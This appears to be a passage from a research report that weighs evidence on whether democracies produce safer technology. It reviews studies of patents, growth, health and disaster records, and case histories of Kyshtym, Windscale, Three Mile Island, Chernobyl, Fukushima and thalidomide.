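Democracy may help inventors by letting information move freely. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, tested this explanation against the alternative that democracy helps by improving market institutions. They studied US patents from 121 countries between 2000 and 2010. They measured the flow of information with a press freedom index, and market institutions with scores for the legal system, monetary stability and business regulation.

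Each extra point on the Polity scale was associated with a rise of 0.93 in the press freedom score, and each point of press freedom with about 0.5% more patents. Multiplying the two gives democracy's effect on patents through information, which is an increase of about 5.9% for a country that moves from −6 to +6 on Polity. The effect through market institutions adds only about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

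These figures cover only part of democracy's effect on invention, and the rest seems to be harmful. Yoon and colleagues found that each additional Polity point went with about 2.9% fewer patents overall. Over 12 points, that compounds to roughly 29% fewer, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The gains through information and markets together offset only about 16% of the direct loss. One explanation they offer is that a transition to democracy can disrupt technologically advanced firms that did well under the old system. However, they also controlled for internet use, which would hide part of democracy's benefit if democracy gets more people online.

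An autocrat may accept less invention to stay in power. *Democracy, Technological Change and Economic Growth*, a paper by the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen, includes a formal model of this choice. Dictators in the model can restrict civil liberties and the spread of information, which reduces growth but improves their chances of staying in power.

If rulers censor mainly what threatens them, censorship should harm some fields more than others. Tayebi (2021) found roughly this pattern in *How Does Democratization Affect the Production of Knowledge?*, using data on up to 129 countries. Democratisation increased citations per paper in social science and business, but had no clear effect on citations in other fields or on patents. Tayebi suggests that authoritarian governments suppress social science because it can call their competence into question. Safety research might be vulnerable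 for the same reason. A paper on why a dam failed is probably more likely to embarrass a minister than one on more efficient turbines.

Academic freedom, which is related to democracy but not the same thing, correlates with patenting. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) combines patent data for 157 countries from 1900 to 2015 with V-Dem's index of academic freedom. A rise of one standard deviation, or roughly 0.3 on the index's 0-to-1 scale, was associated with 41% more patent applications two years later and 29% more citations to a country's patents after five years. Controlling for income, population and migration reduced the figure for applications to about 32%. American academic freedom fell by 0.15 between 2011 and 2021, so if the effect is causal, the loss of innovation could be substantial.

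The link between academic freedom and patents may not be causal, however. To isolate the effect of academic freedom, Audretsch and colleagues predicted it from how democratic a country had been five years earlier. This works only if democracy affects patents through academic freedom alone. If a free press also helps inventors, as Yoon and colleagues argue, the method wrongly attributes that benefit to academic freedom. The estimates are also unstable, with the effect on citations rising from 29% to about 215% under this method. Audretsch and colleagues also counted applications by where inventors filed them, which raises Seo and Lee's objection about foreigners again.

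*Economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (2025) covers US states from 2000 to 2023, a period when some of them weakened their democracies through voter suppression and gerrymandering. Business spending on research fell substantially in those states, as did patenting, but income per person did not systematically fall. American states share a currency, a federal government and a patent office, so they are easier to compare than countries. But companies can move a laboratory across a state border much more easily than across a national one, so part of the decline may reflect research that moved to other states.

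### Does dividing power help?

Sah and Stiglitz's model suggests that a society will try more new ideas if inventors who are rejected in one place can try another. Many social scientists have believed that decentralized government helps innovation for a similar reason. If the federal government won't fund a line of research, a state government may. An established industry should also find it harder to capture many governments than one.

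Taylor (2007), in *Political Decentralization and Technological Innovation*, tested the belief that political decentralization promotes innovation, using data on patents, scientific publications and high-technology exports. He counted a state as decentralized if it shared power with local governments or divided power among national institutions such as the executive, legislature and courts. Decentralized states had no advantage on any of the measures, whichever statistical approach he used. France, Sweden, Israel and Finland have centralized governments but are at or near the technological frontier. Australia, Austria and India are decentralized and have not matched the success of Germany or the United States.

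Taylor's result counts against the idea that more veto points in government lead to more invention. It doesn't rule out benefits from other kinds of decentralization, because a country with a centralized government can still have hundreds of independent companies and investors, which may matter more to inventors than a federal system does.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from using patents to measure invention. Patent counts miss inventions that companies keep secret or governments classify. A foreign company seeks a US patent when it hopes to sell in the United States, so a country that opens to trade as it democratises may receive more US patents without inventing more. Domestic applications avoid this problem, but they may rise because the national patent office has made applying cheaper or easier.

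Democracy may also take longer to affect invention than some studies allow for. Suppose a new democracy reforms its universities three years after its first free election, researchers then need six years to produce an invention, and the patent office takes two years to approve it. The first resulting patent would appear eleven years after the election. Yoon and colleagues looked for effects two years after a change in democracy, and Seo and Lee mostly used similarly short lags.

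Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Democracy’s limited impact on innovation*, studied an even shorter period. They compared 61 developing countries from 2013 to 2020, using a broad index that covers creative goods and online creativity as well as technology, and found no significant effect by any of three methods. Few countries change much in eight years, so the study could easily have missed a slow benefit. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that even the two decades a transition typically takes may be too short for new institutions to stimulate innovation. They may be right, but Gao and colleagues found no direct benefit in 47 years of data, and if every null result is explained this way, the claim that democracy helps innovation becomes impossible to refute.

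The choice of controls matters too, as it does with income. Seo and Lee held research spending constant, which hides any benefit from elected governments funding more research. But without this control, they might have credited democracy with the effects of research budgets that the previous regime had planned.

Finally, Tayebi's sample contains only 38 democratisations and 29 reversals, spread over very different regions and decades, so a few unusual countries can change the result. On balance, open information and academic freedom probably help inventors, but there is little reliable evidence that introducing elections raises a country's patent count within a decade or two.

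### Economic growth

The case that democracy raises income is stronger. Tudor reviewed fifteen peer-reviewed studies from the past decade that each covered a large global sample over at least thirty years. Thirteen found a robust positive effect of democracy on growth. The other two found benefits only under certain conditions or through indirect routes such as education and political stability. Most estimates of the long-run gain are 10–20% of income per person. A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7% a year, which is valuable but easy to miss in any one country.

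The best-known of these studies is *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and three other economists. They combined two democracy indices into a yes-or-no measure, so that a small change in one score wouldn't count as a transition. They also controlled for past income, because countries often democratise during an economic crisis and the recovery could look like a benefit of democracy.

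To account for other hidden causes, they used the tendency of democracy to spread through a region in waves. If a country democratises because its neighbours have, its transition has less to do with its own economic prospects. According to Eberhardt, an economist who has studied the same question, this method suggests that a permanent transition raises income per person by 31%. He also cites a study of the years 1820 to 2000 in which a one-standard-deviation rise in democracy increased income by 96%. These estimates differ widely, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

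The method's weakness is that neighbours can affect a country's income in ways other than through democracy. When communist governments fell across Eastern Europe between 1989 and 1991, their countries changed their economic systems and lost established trading partners at about the same time. A regional wave of democracy can therefore bring economic changes that have nothing to do with elections. Still, the finding doesn't depend on this method alone, since most of the studies Tudor reviewed agree on the direction of the effect.

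Growth also varies widely around the average, as Becker described. In every decade since the 1960s, autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies. Democracies grew faster than autocracies in South Asia between 1990 and 2018, but more slowly in the Middle East between 1983 and 2012. China's rise is compatible with democracy having a positive average effect, but it shows that rapid technological progress doesn't require elections.

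Democracy could raise income without clearly raising the number of patents, because most countries grow largely by adopting machines and methods invented elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that democratic countries are better placed to receive technology from countries with similar political systems. Growth can also come from better schools or less corruption, so a rise in income is only indirect evidence about technology.

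### Population health

Health studies come closer to measuring benefit because they measure survival. Tudor cites more than fifty recent statistical analyses in support of a broad consensus that democracies prevent early death better than autocracies. One study of 1962 to 2002 found that democracies had 17 fewer infant deaths per thousand than autocracies, after controlling for other factors. Another associated a transition to a fully free press with 1.6 more years of life expectancy.

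Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2019) extended this work to adults, with data from 1980 to 2016. According to Tudor, each extra point on a measure of a country's past democracy was associated with 2% fewer deaths from several noncommunicable diseases. Democratic history also predicted changes within countries better than GDP did. The diseases include heart disease and cancer, whose treatment takes years and so depends on a working health system rather than a single campaign.

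However, a measure of democratic history tends to rise each year that a country stays democratic. If the country's hospitals improve over the same decades for some other reason, the improvement will look like an effect of democracy.

Research on tens of thousands of mothers in sub-Saharan Africa largely avoids this problem by comparing infants born to the same mother at different times. Infant deaths fell when multiparty elections brought in a new leader, but not where elections kept the incumbent in power or where there was no contest. This is good evidence that competitive elections can save lives, although foreign donors may also send more aid after a change of leader.

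Reporting bias probably doesn't explain the health results, because autocracies that hide infant deaths make democracies' advantage look smaller than it is. Missing countries are more worrying, because if researchers have to leave out a successful autocracy that publishes too little data, autocracies as a group will look worse than they are.

The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of health care. Tudor reports that democracies do no better than autocracies on child malnutrition, the prevention of diarrhoea or immunization coverage. Vaccination is one of the clearest examples of a beneficial technology that a government has to deliver, and a determined one-party state can evidently deliver it as well as an elected government. This may be because the vaccines already exist and the task is mostly to organize clinics and staff.

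Elections also spread health benefits unevenly. Across Africa, infant deaths fell only in rural areas, possibly because most voters live there. Poor and marginalized citizens everywhere are less likely to share in the gains. Selectorate theory would predict both patterns.

### What these measures say about beneficial technology

Patent counts don't measure safety. A patent on a pesticide that later poisons farm workers counts as much as a patent on a vaccine, and the total doesn't fall when the harm comes to light. Counting citations doesn't solve this, because engineers also cite influential designs that are dangerous. Inventions can even serve repression, as Chinese demand for facial recognition shows. So even if democracies did patent more, their technology wouldn't necessarily be safer or better used.

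Income is also an incomplete measure of whether technology is safe and beneficial. GDP includes both what a chemical plant produces and what a government spends on cleaning up after it explodes, but doesn't subtract the deaths. A rise in average income doesn't show who benefits, and it can occur while a government uses new technology to watch its critics.

Death rates are the best of these measures because they reflect both the good and the harm from everything people use, including imported technology. They support the claim that democracies turn resources into longer lives, but they can't be used to tell how much of the gain comes from better medicine, cleaner water or larger health budgets. They also don't reflect the risk of disasters that haven't happened yet. A reactor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year has a 95% chance of running for fifty years without one,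 so fifty years of mortality data would probably not reflect the danger.

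## Evidence on accidents and disasters

Disasters barely affect most national death rates, so researchers study them separately. Natural disasters are easier to interpret because governments influence how many people an earthquake kills, through building codes, warnings and rescue services, but not when it strikes or how strong it is. Governments also influence whether a technological disaster, meaning a large accident caused by people or machines, happens at all. Technological disasters are therefore more relevant to this report's question, but the evidence on them is weaker.

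Most of the statistical studies rely on one source, the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), maintained by a research centre at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. It covers more than 22,000 disasters since 1900. An event qualifies if it leads to at least ten reported deaths, at least a hundred people reported as affected, a declared state of emergency, or a call for international help. The centre's staff gather reports from UN agencies, charities, insurers, research institutes and the press. A disaster therefore enters the database only if someone reports it, and a government can make an event qualify by declaring an emergency.

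### Deaths after natural disasters

In the best-known study of politics and disaster deaths, the economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that death tolls were significantly higher in less democratic countries, and lower where there was less corruption and a stronger rule of law. Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper later found that democracies and less corrupt countries were, on average, better prepared for earthquakes.

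Selectorate theory could explain this. In a 2012 test of the theory, Alejandro Quiroz Flores and Alastair Smith found that disaster deaths shorten the careers of leaders with large winning coalitions but have little effect on the careers of those with small ones.

But a leader who wants to prevent deaths still needs officials who can carry out orders. In *Gimme Shelter*, Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) therefore asked whether democracy helps only where institutions work well. Using EM-DAT data on 125 countries (1,958 annual observations), they examined the average number of people affected per natural disaster, meaning people who needed urgent help such as food, shelter or medical care. They measured democracy with a V-Dem index that also reflects how equally a society shares power and public services. Their measure of institutional quality combined ratings of corruption, law and order, and the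 bureaucracy. Democracy and institutional quality were each scored from 0 to 10.

In Ahlbom and Povitkina's analysis, before they controlled for other variables, each additional point of democracy was associated with about 36% fewer people affected by disasters. They report the figure as 56.5%, but that is the increase in people affected when a country scores one point lower. Income explains much of the difference. Once they controlled for income, population and the number of disasters, the figure for democracy fell to about 13% and was only marginally significant. The separate association with institutional quality almost disappeared.

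They then let the effect of democracy depend on institutional quality. In this model, the effect of one more point of democracy on the natural logarithm of the number affected is

0.471 − 0.106 × institutional quality

The table converts this into percentages.

| Institutional quality | People affected per disaster, for each extra point of democracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% more |
| 4 | 5% more |
| 6 | 15% fewer |
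| 8 | 31% fewer |
| 10 | 45% fewer |

Democracy is associated with less suffering where institutional quality is at least 6, about the level of Poland. These cases make up 22% of the sample. Below 3, about the level of Bangladesh, democracy is associated with more suffering, but only 8% of the sample falls in that range. The remaining 70% shows no clear link.

It's surprising that democracy would make things worse anywhere. Ahlbom and Povitkina suggest that short-sighted elected governments with weak bureaucracies handle evacuations badly, while autocrats try to protect their legitimacy by providing more emergency aid. The figures may also partly reflect who gets counted. Charities and journalists can work more freely in a poor democracy than in a poor autocracy, so they may find more of the people who need help. Differences in counting could also explain why, among the least democratic countries,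 better institutions were associated with more people affected. A competent bureaucracy may register victims whom an incompetent one overlooks.

All of these results come from comparing countries. When Ahlbom and Povitkina looked at changes within countries over time, they found no significant effect of democracy, institutional quality or the two combined. They point out that both change slowly, and that shelters and roads can outlast the government that built them. That may be so, but then the study can't rule out lasting national differences, such as a long history of strict building codes, as the real cause.

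Two other features of the study could bias its results in democracy's favor. V-Dem's scores didn't then cover some well-run autocracies, such as Singapore and Qatar. The index also gives higher scores for equal access to health care, so it already includes some of the public services that protect people in a disaster. But the main pattern held when Ahlbom and Povitkina used a democracy measure that covers those autocracies and leaves out equality.

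Turkey shows how democracy and weak institutions can interact. Corruption in construction had left many buildings unsafe, and a series of disasters in the 1990s killed people in them. The Turkish press attacked the government's emergency planning as incompetent, and the government responded more efficiently to the Bingöl earthquake in 2003. Press freedom helped the country learn, but only after people had died, as we would expect if voters pay little attention to prevention.

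### Corruption and technological disasters

*Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura 2011) studies how often accidents happen rather than how many people they kill. Yamamura expected corruption to cause accidents in two main ways. Officials may sell licences to people who couldn't pass the test, such as unqualified airline pilots. They may also favour building large new projects over maintaining existing roads and power lines, because new construction offers more opportunities for bribes. Vito Tanzi and Hamid Davoodi had already found that more corrupt countries had a smaller share of their paved roads in good condition and lost more electricity before it reached customers.

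Yamamura counted the industrial, transport and other technological disasters recorded in the EM-DAT disaster database for each of 98 countries from 1984 to 2008. He measured corruption mainly with the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG), a commercial rating from 0 to 6 that gives cleaner governments higher scores. In the simplest comparison, countries scoring above 3 averaged 1.17 disasters a year, while the more corrupt countries averaged 2.58.

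That comparison doesn't allow for income or size, so he also estimated an equation of this form:

log(expected disasters) = country effect + year effect + b × corruption score + controls

The controls are income per person, population, government consumption, trade, and industry's share of the economy. Yamamura estimated the equation with a negative binomial model. Poisson regression, the simpler method, assumes that each count's variance equals its expected value, but in his data the average is 1.70 disasters per country per year and the variance is about 23. More than half of the annual counts are zero, and the highest is 71. The negative binomial model has an extra parameter for this spread, without which the results would look more certain than they are.

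Since the equation is in logarithms, a coefficient of −0.09 means that the expected number of disasters is about 9% lower for each extra point on the corruption score (e^−0.09 ≈ 0.91). The table gives this and his other main estimates.

| Corruption score and method | Coefficient | Change in disasters for each point cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| ICRG, yearly data | −0.09 | 9% fewer |
| World Bank, yearly data | −0.21 | 19% fewer |
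| ICRG, five-year averages | −0.21 | 19% fewer |
| ICRG, predicted from law and religion, with country effects | −1.35 to −2.50 | 74–92% fewer |
| ICRG, predicted from law and religion, without country effects | −0.81 to −1.07 | 56–66% fewer |

The first three rows are believable. Japan scored about 4 and Haiti about 1.5, so by the first estimate, a country that moved from Haiti's score to Japan's would have about 20% fewer disasters.

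In the last two rows, Yamamura tries to show that corruption causes the disasters. A hidden factor might affect both, or a deadly accident might expose bribery and so worsen a country's score, so he predicted corruption from whether a country's legal system is of French or British origin and how much of its population is Catholic. No accident in the 1990s could have changed a country's legal origin. But this method works only if law and religion affect accidents through corruption alone, and legal traditions also differ in how easily an injured worker can sue, which could also affect accidents. The results are too large to take literally. His central estimate with country effects, −1.44, implies that closing the corruption gap between Haiti and Japan would eliminate 97% of technological disasters.

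Reporting bias threatens the basic finding less, because officials who take bribes to ignore a fault probably also want to hide the accident that follows. Suppose a one-point improvement in the corruption score raises the share of accidents that reach EM-DAT from 80% to 85%. A recorded fall of 9% in accidents would then mean a true fall of 14%.

However, the study doesn't estimate democracy's effect. Yamamura acknowledges that how much corruption weakens safety rules seems to depend on how democratic a country is, and he relies on the country effects to control for this. Country effects can control for democracy only where its level stays constant, as in Sweden or China over these years, and even there they combine its effect with those of the country's other fixed traits. South Korea, Hungary and Indonesia were all in the sample and all democratised during the period. If their governments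 also became less corrupt, the corruption coefficient may include some of the benefit of elections. If democratisation brought more corruption, as it can when new parties need money, the coefficient could be wrong in other ways.

The study supports the claim that honest administration prevents accidents. That matters for democracy only to the extent that democracies are less corrupt, which the study didn't test.

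### Deregulation and trade

Governments can also weaken safety rules openly, by repealing them or not enforcing them. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* (Blanton and Peksen, 2018) covers 127 countries from 1981 to 2011. Economic liberalization as a whole was associated with significantly more industrial disasters, as were two parts of it, business-friendly regulation and openness to foreign trade and capital.

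*Dying for Globalization?* (Blanton and Peksen, 2017), an earlier study by the same researchers, covered 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found a similar link between economic globalization and accidents. Policies that encourage globalization, such as removing trade barriers, were more strongly associated with accidents than trade and investment themselves were. This fits the researchers' explanation that governments competing for business neglect worker safety.

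These findings complicate the case for democracy, since elected governments often choose such policies. Many countries in Eastern Europe opened their markets and held their first free elections at about the same time. If their accidents then increased, ignoring market reform could lead researchers to attribute its effects to democracy. But controlling for market reform would hide any harm that newly elected governments caused by deregulating too fast.

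It's also unclear whether each factory became more dangerous. A country that opens to foreign investors may double its number of chemical plants and then have twice as many explosions, even though each plant is as safe as before. Researchers therefore need a measure of exposure, such as hours worked or tonnes of chemicals produced. Few poor countries have reliable figures for either over several decades.

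Yamamura's results on trade show how fragile these findings can be. When he included both country and year effects in his analysis of yearly data, an increase in a country's trade from 50% to 100% of its national income went with about 25% fewer technological disasters. When he left out the year effects, the same increase went with about 29% more. He had no firm expectation about the direction, because imported machines often have better safety features, but having more machines also creates more chances for accidents. Blanton and Peksen's distinction between trade policies and trade flows may explain part of the disagreement, since Yamamura measured only the flows.

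### Income and recorded disasters

Income could also explain why democracies seem safer. Tselios and Tompkins, in *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, compared income with political factors in data on 224 countries and territories from 1960 to 2016. They used a fixed effects logit model to estimate how each factor changes the odds that a country has at least one disaster in the EM-DAT database in a given year. Countries that had a disaster every year, or never had one, don't contribute to the estimates.

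They concluded that socioeconomic factors matter more than political ones. In their basic model, a doubling of income per person was associated with about 42% lower odds of a natural disaster, whereas Kahn had found that richer countries don't have fewer natural disasters. The odds of a technological disaster were only about 10% lower, and chance could explain that reduction. Population density mattered far more for technological disasters. A 10% increase in density was associated with about 29% higher odds of one. This makes sense because the same explosion kills more people in a crowded city, so it is more likely to reach the ten deaths required for inclusion in the database.

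It made no difference whether the left or the right governed. Federalism had contradictory effects on technological disasters. Countries with autonomous regions, or whose provinces could tax, spend or legislate, were less likely to have one, but countries whose regions scored higher on an index of self-rule were more likely to have one. Like Taylor's results on innovation, these findings provide little evidence that dividing power between levels of government makes technology better.

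The strangest result is that the odds of a disaster rose with "voice and accountability", a World Bank score for how freely people can choose their government, speak, organize and publish. Between 1996 and 2016, a one-point rise on its scale of roughly −2.5 to 2.5 went with 91% higher odds of a disaster of either kind. For example, a 50% chance of a disaster in a given year would become 66%. The link also appeared for natural disasters alone, and for floods and storms.

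A free press is much more likely to make storm damage known than to leave people less prepared for storms. Elected governments may also be quicker to declare emergencies, since voters reward relief spending, and a declaration alone is enough to put an event in EM-DAT. Tselios and Tompkins suspected a problem with the governance data, but the disaster data seem at least as likely to be flawed. Their result is probably better evidence of reporting bias than of any danger from democracy.

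Tselios and Tompkins's study also casts some doubt on Yamamura's findings. They found that a one-point improvement in control of corruption was associated with 72% higher odds of a disaster, while Yamamura had found fewer disasters where scores were better on an index from the same World Bank project. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Yamamura counted technological disasters and this estimate covers the chance of any disaster. Less corrupt governments may also report more floods. Still, because similar data gave opposite results, we shouldn't put much weight on the exact size of either effect.

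### Severe accidents in the energy industry

Accident records are better for energy than for most industries. Between 1969 and 2000, 1,870 accidents worldwide in the production and supply of coal, oil, gas and hydropower killed at least five people each, and 81,258 in total. About 79% of these accidents and 89% of the deaths occurred outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries. The average accident killed about 49 people outside the OECD and 23 inside it.

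The failure of the Banqiao and Shimantan dams in China heavily affects these averages. It killed about 26,000 people, nearly a third of the worldwide total for the whole period, and without it the average outside the OECD would be about 31 deaths. The dam failure is the kind of extreme loss that Becker's argument about autocracies would predict, but a single case can't establish a pattern. The averages also leave out most of the harm from Chernobyl, where by every estimate later deaths from cancer far outnumber the immediate ones.

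OECD membership is a poor measure of democracy. Spain and Portugal belonged while they were dictatorships, and India has never been a member. The gap between members and non-members probably reflects wealth more than elections. Non-members also include the countries that mine much of the world's coal by dangerous methods, so some of the gap comes from what those countries produce.

Incomplete records in China probably make the gap look smaller than it was. Analysts regard the figures on Chinese coal accidents as representative only from 1994 to 1999, because so many earlier accidents went unreported. Insurance claims would be even more misleading. OECD countries accounted for 78% of insured losses, mainly because more of their property was insured and it cost more to replace.

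### Accountability without elections

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of elections from those of other kinds of accountability, because the two usually go together, but comparisons within one autocracy can. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied Chinese companies and found that workers died at higher rates in those with senior executives who had government connections. Elections can't explain the difference, because all the companies operated under the same one-party state. The most likely reason is that inspectors didn't make the connected companies follow costly safety rules.

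The gap was smaller in provinces where safety officials needed to meet safety targets to win promotion. This suggests that accountability to superiors can partly replace accountability to voters, and that an autocracy can make industry safer if its leaders want to. But an official whose career depends on keeping deaths low also has a reason to hide them. Some of the improvement may therefore be underreporting, and without independent reporters it's hard to know how much.

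The Sichuan earthquake of 2008 shows what can happen when the people harmed can't hold anyone responsible. About 70,000 people died, including close to 10,000 children, and some 7,000 classrooms collapsed. Yamamura recounts that parents protested about the schools' poor construction, and local officials offered them money to sign contracts promising not to raise the issue again. The central government told news organizations not to report on the schools. According to Ahlbom and Povitkina, Chinese coverage focused on soldiers and senior officials as heroes of the rescue. The state mounted a large rescue operation, so it wasn't indifferent to the victims, but it suppressed information that would have helped people identify other dangerous schools.

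### Errors in the records

Researchers can measure deaths after natural disasters fairly well. Seismographs in other countries record an earthquake's strength whatever the local government says, so researchers can compare death tolls from shocks of similar size. Large numbers of deaths are also hard to hide completely. As with infant deaths, any that autocracies do hide make democracies' advantage look smaller than it is. Reporting bias therefore probably doesn't explain that advantage, though income and institutional quality remain serious alternative explanations.

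Accident rates are much harder to measure. EM-DAT lists only 1,054 industrial disasters worldwide between 1995 and 2021, or about 39 a year. Of the 1,054, three involved radiation. About 68% occurred in Asia, but Asia also has more than half of the world's people and much of its manufacturing, so that figure alone is weak evidence of how safe Asian factories are. If eight workers die in separate accidents at a factory in one year, EM-DAT will normally record none of those deaths. It never records near misses, which could warn engineers about a faulty design. Its definition of an industrial disaster is also loose enough to include a 1996 outbreak of food poisoning that made about 10,000 people ill in the Japanese city of Sakai.

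When studies count accidents, missing reports make autocracies look safer than they are. Missing reports can have the opposite effect on averages per disaster, such as the one Ahlbom and Povitkina used. Suppose two countries each have ten disasters, nine that affect 1,000 people and one that affects 91,000. The true average is 10,000 people per disaster in both. If the more secretive country conceals five of the small disasters, its recorded average rises to 19,000, so it appears much worse at protecting its people even though the two countries are equally safe. Ahlbom and Povitkina controlled for the number of recorded disasters, which may remove some of this distortion but can't restore the missing events.

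## Four technologies under democratic and autocratic governments

Nuclear power, the drug thalidomide, leaded petrol and biological weapons are useful case studies because democracies and autocracies both had to decide what to do about each, and because only some of the outcomes support the claim that democracies produce safer technology. Detailed histories can show who knew about a hazard, who hid it and what finally forced a change, but a few hand-picked cases can't establish how often such things happen.

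### Nuclear accidents

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths it caused. Mayak and its closed city didn't appear on public maps, so the accident took its name from the nearby town of Kyshtym. A regional newspaper attributed the strange lights in the sky to the aurora. The authorities moved 10,000 to 12,000 people out of the contaminated area over nearly two years without telling them why.

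The Soviet government admitted the explosion only in 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had described it in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority had dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA could have confirmed his account, because it had reports of the accident by about 1960, but it released nothing until 1977, after campaigners had requested its files under the Freedom of Information Act. Inside the Soviet Union, no newspaper, court or opposition party was free to investigate. As a result, engineers elsewhere who stored similar waste could not learn from the mistake for almost twenty years.

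Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, workers at Windscale in north-west England discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. Radioactive iodine drifted over nearby farms, and within days the government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of countryside. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, ordered an inquiry, which finished in about two weeks. He refused to publish its full report because he was seeking nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared the criticisms would alarm the Americans. The public got a shorter version that November and the full text in 1988.

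Britain protected milk drinkers at once but hid its investigators' findings for almost as long as the Soviet Union hid an entire accident. The government never restarted either Windscale reactor. It created a nuclear inspectorate, but the inspectorate at first had no power over the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. An official estimate in 1988 attributed about 100 eventual cancer deaths to the fire, though later studies haven't found such a rise in cancer deaths.

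On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a commercial nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Operators who believed the valve had closed cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. That morning, the owner assured the public that there was no danger. By the afternoon, the state's lieutenant governor had told reporters that the company had misled him about how complicated the situation was. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on health.

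President Carter appointed a commission, which reported seven months after the accident. It found that the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and that operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged his superiors to warn other customers, but the company sent no warning. The commission also concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as then organised, was unable to do its job. The regulator later imposed stricter rules on training and control rooms, and the power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of near misses.

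Soviet specialists also had warnings before the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. During tests at a Lithuanian reactor of the same type in 1983, they had noticed that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. They did not fix the design or make sure that operators understood the danger. Officials had also withheld from staff at other plants details of a serious accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975.

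The authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town of nearly 50,000 people beside the Chernobyl plant, about 36 hours after the explosion. They told the rest of the country nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout and Swedish diplomats had asked about it in Moscow. The May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead three days later. The historian Andy Bruno observes in *A New Environmental History of Socialist States* that the accident and the initial cover-up did much to create the Soviet Union's reputation for extreme environmental damage.

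About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident, and estimates of the eventual deaths from cancer run from 4,000 to more than 16,000. By 2005, more than 6,000 people who had been children or teenagers at the time had developed thyroid cancer, many of them probably because they had drunk contaminated milk. The Windscale fire released far less iodine, so how quickly each government acted on contaminated milk is a fairer basis for comparing them than the harm that followed.

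That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a surprisingly full account of the accident but mostly blamed the operators. Soviet and international investigators did not publicly give more weight to the faulty design until the early 1990s. The Soviet Union did modify its other reactors of this type. Within five months of the explosion, governments had also agreed on a treaty that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

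Japan was a rich liberal democracy with long experience of nuclear power when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The flood knocked out the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but the plant could withstand only about 6. Managers asked for further study and put off building defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15-metre estimate four days before the disaster, and the public learned of it that August. The company took two months to acknowledge the meltdowns, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown".

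For the first time, the Japanese parliament set up an independent commission with the power to demand documents. In July 2012, the commission concluded that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had repeatedly let the company delay safety measures. When an inspector reported in 2000 that TEPCO had concealed damage to a reactor, the regulator's officials revealed his name to the company, and the public didn't hear about the falsified records for two years.

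Capture can also weaken a company's own sense of responsibility. Ten years after the disaster, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) recalled an earlier complaint that operators could excuse any failing by saying they had met the government's standards. In September 2012, Japan made a new agency outside the ministry responsible for nuclear safety, and a year later every reactor in the country was idle until it could meet stricter rules. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, but the evacuation killed far more people, many of them elderly hospital patients.

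Defenders of democracy can point out that people near Windscale, Three Mile Island and Fukushima knew about the accidents within hours or days. A free press made it hard for officials to deny an accident, and the American and Japanese inquiries publicly condemned the regulators. A critic would reply that most of this scrutiny came too late to prevent the accidents. At Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, specialists had recognised a danger years earlier, but their warnings stayed inside a company or ministry, where the public never heard them.

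These accidents are good evidence that democracies warn the public sooner, but poor evidence that they have fewer accidents. Military secrecy also explains part of the contrast, since the two longest concealments involved plants that made plutonium for weapons. Chernobyl is the better test of Soviet secrecy because it was a civilian power station.

### Thalidomide

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to many pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug can severely damage a fetus when taken early in pregnancy. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations, about half of them West German.

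West Germany was a democracy with a free press, but a company could sell a new medicine there without first proving to an official that it was safe. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a history of a later drug dispute, lists this lack of effective law among the factors that worsened the thalidomide disaster. It also mentions heavy use of medicines, poor communication between scientists and clinicians, and a government that thought highly of the country's drug industry, which was the second largest in the world.

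*Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* recounts that two doctors independently linked thalidomide to the birth defects. One of them, the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz, warned Grünenthal in mid-November 1961. The company withdrew the drug less than two weeks later, just after a Sunday newspaper reported his suspicions. Publicity brought a quick withdrawal once someone had found the problem, but the drug had already been on sale for four years.

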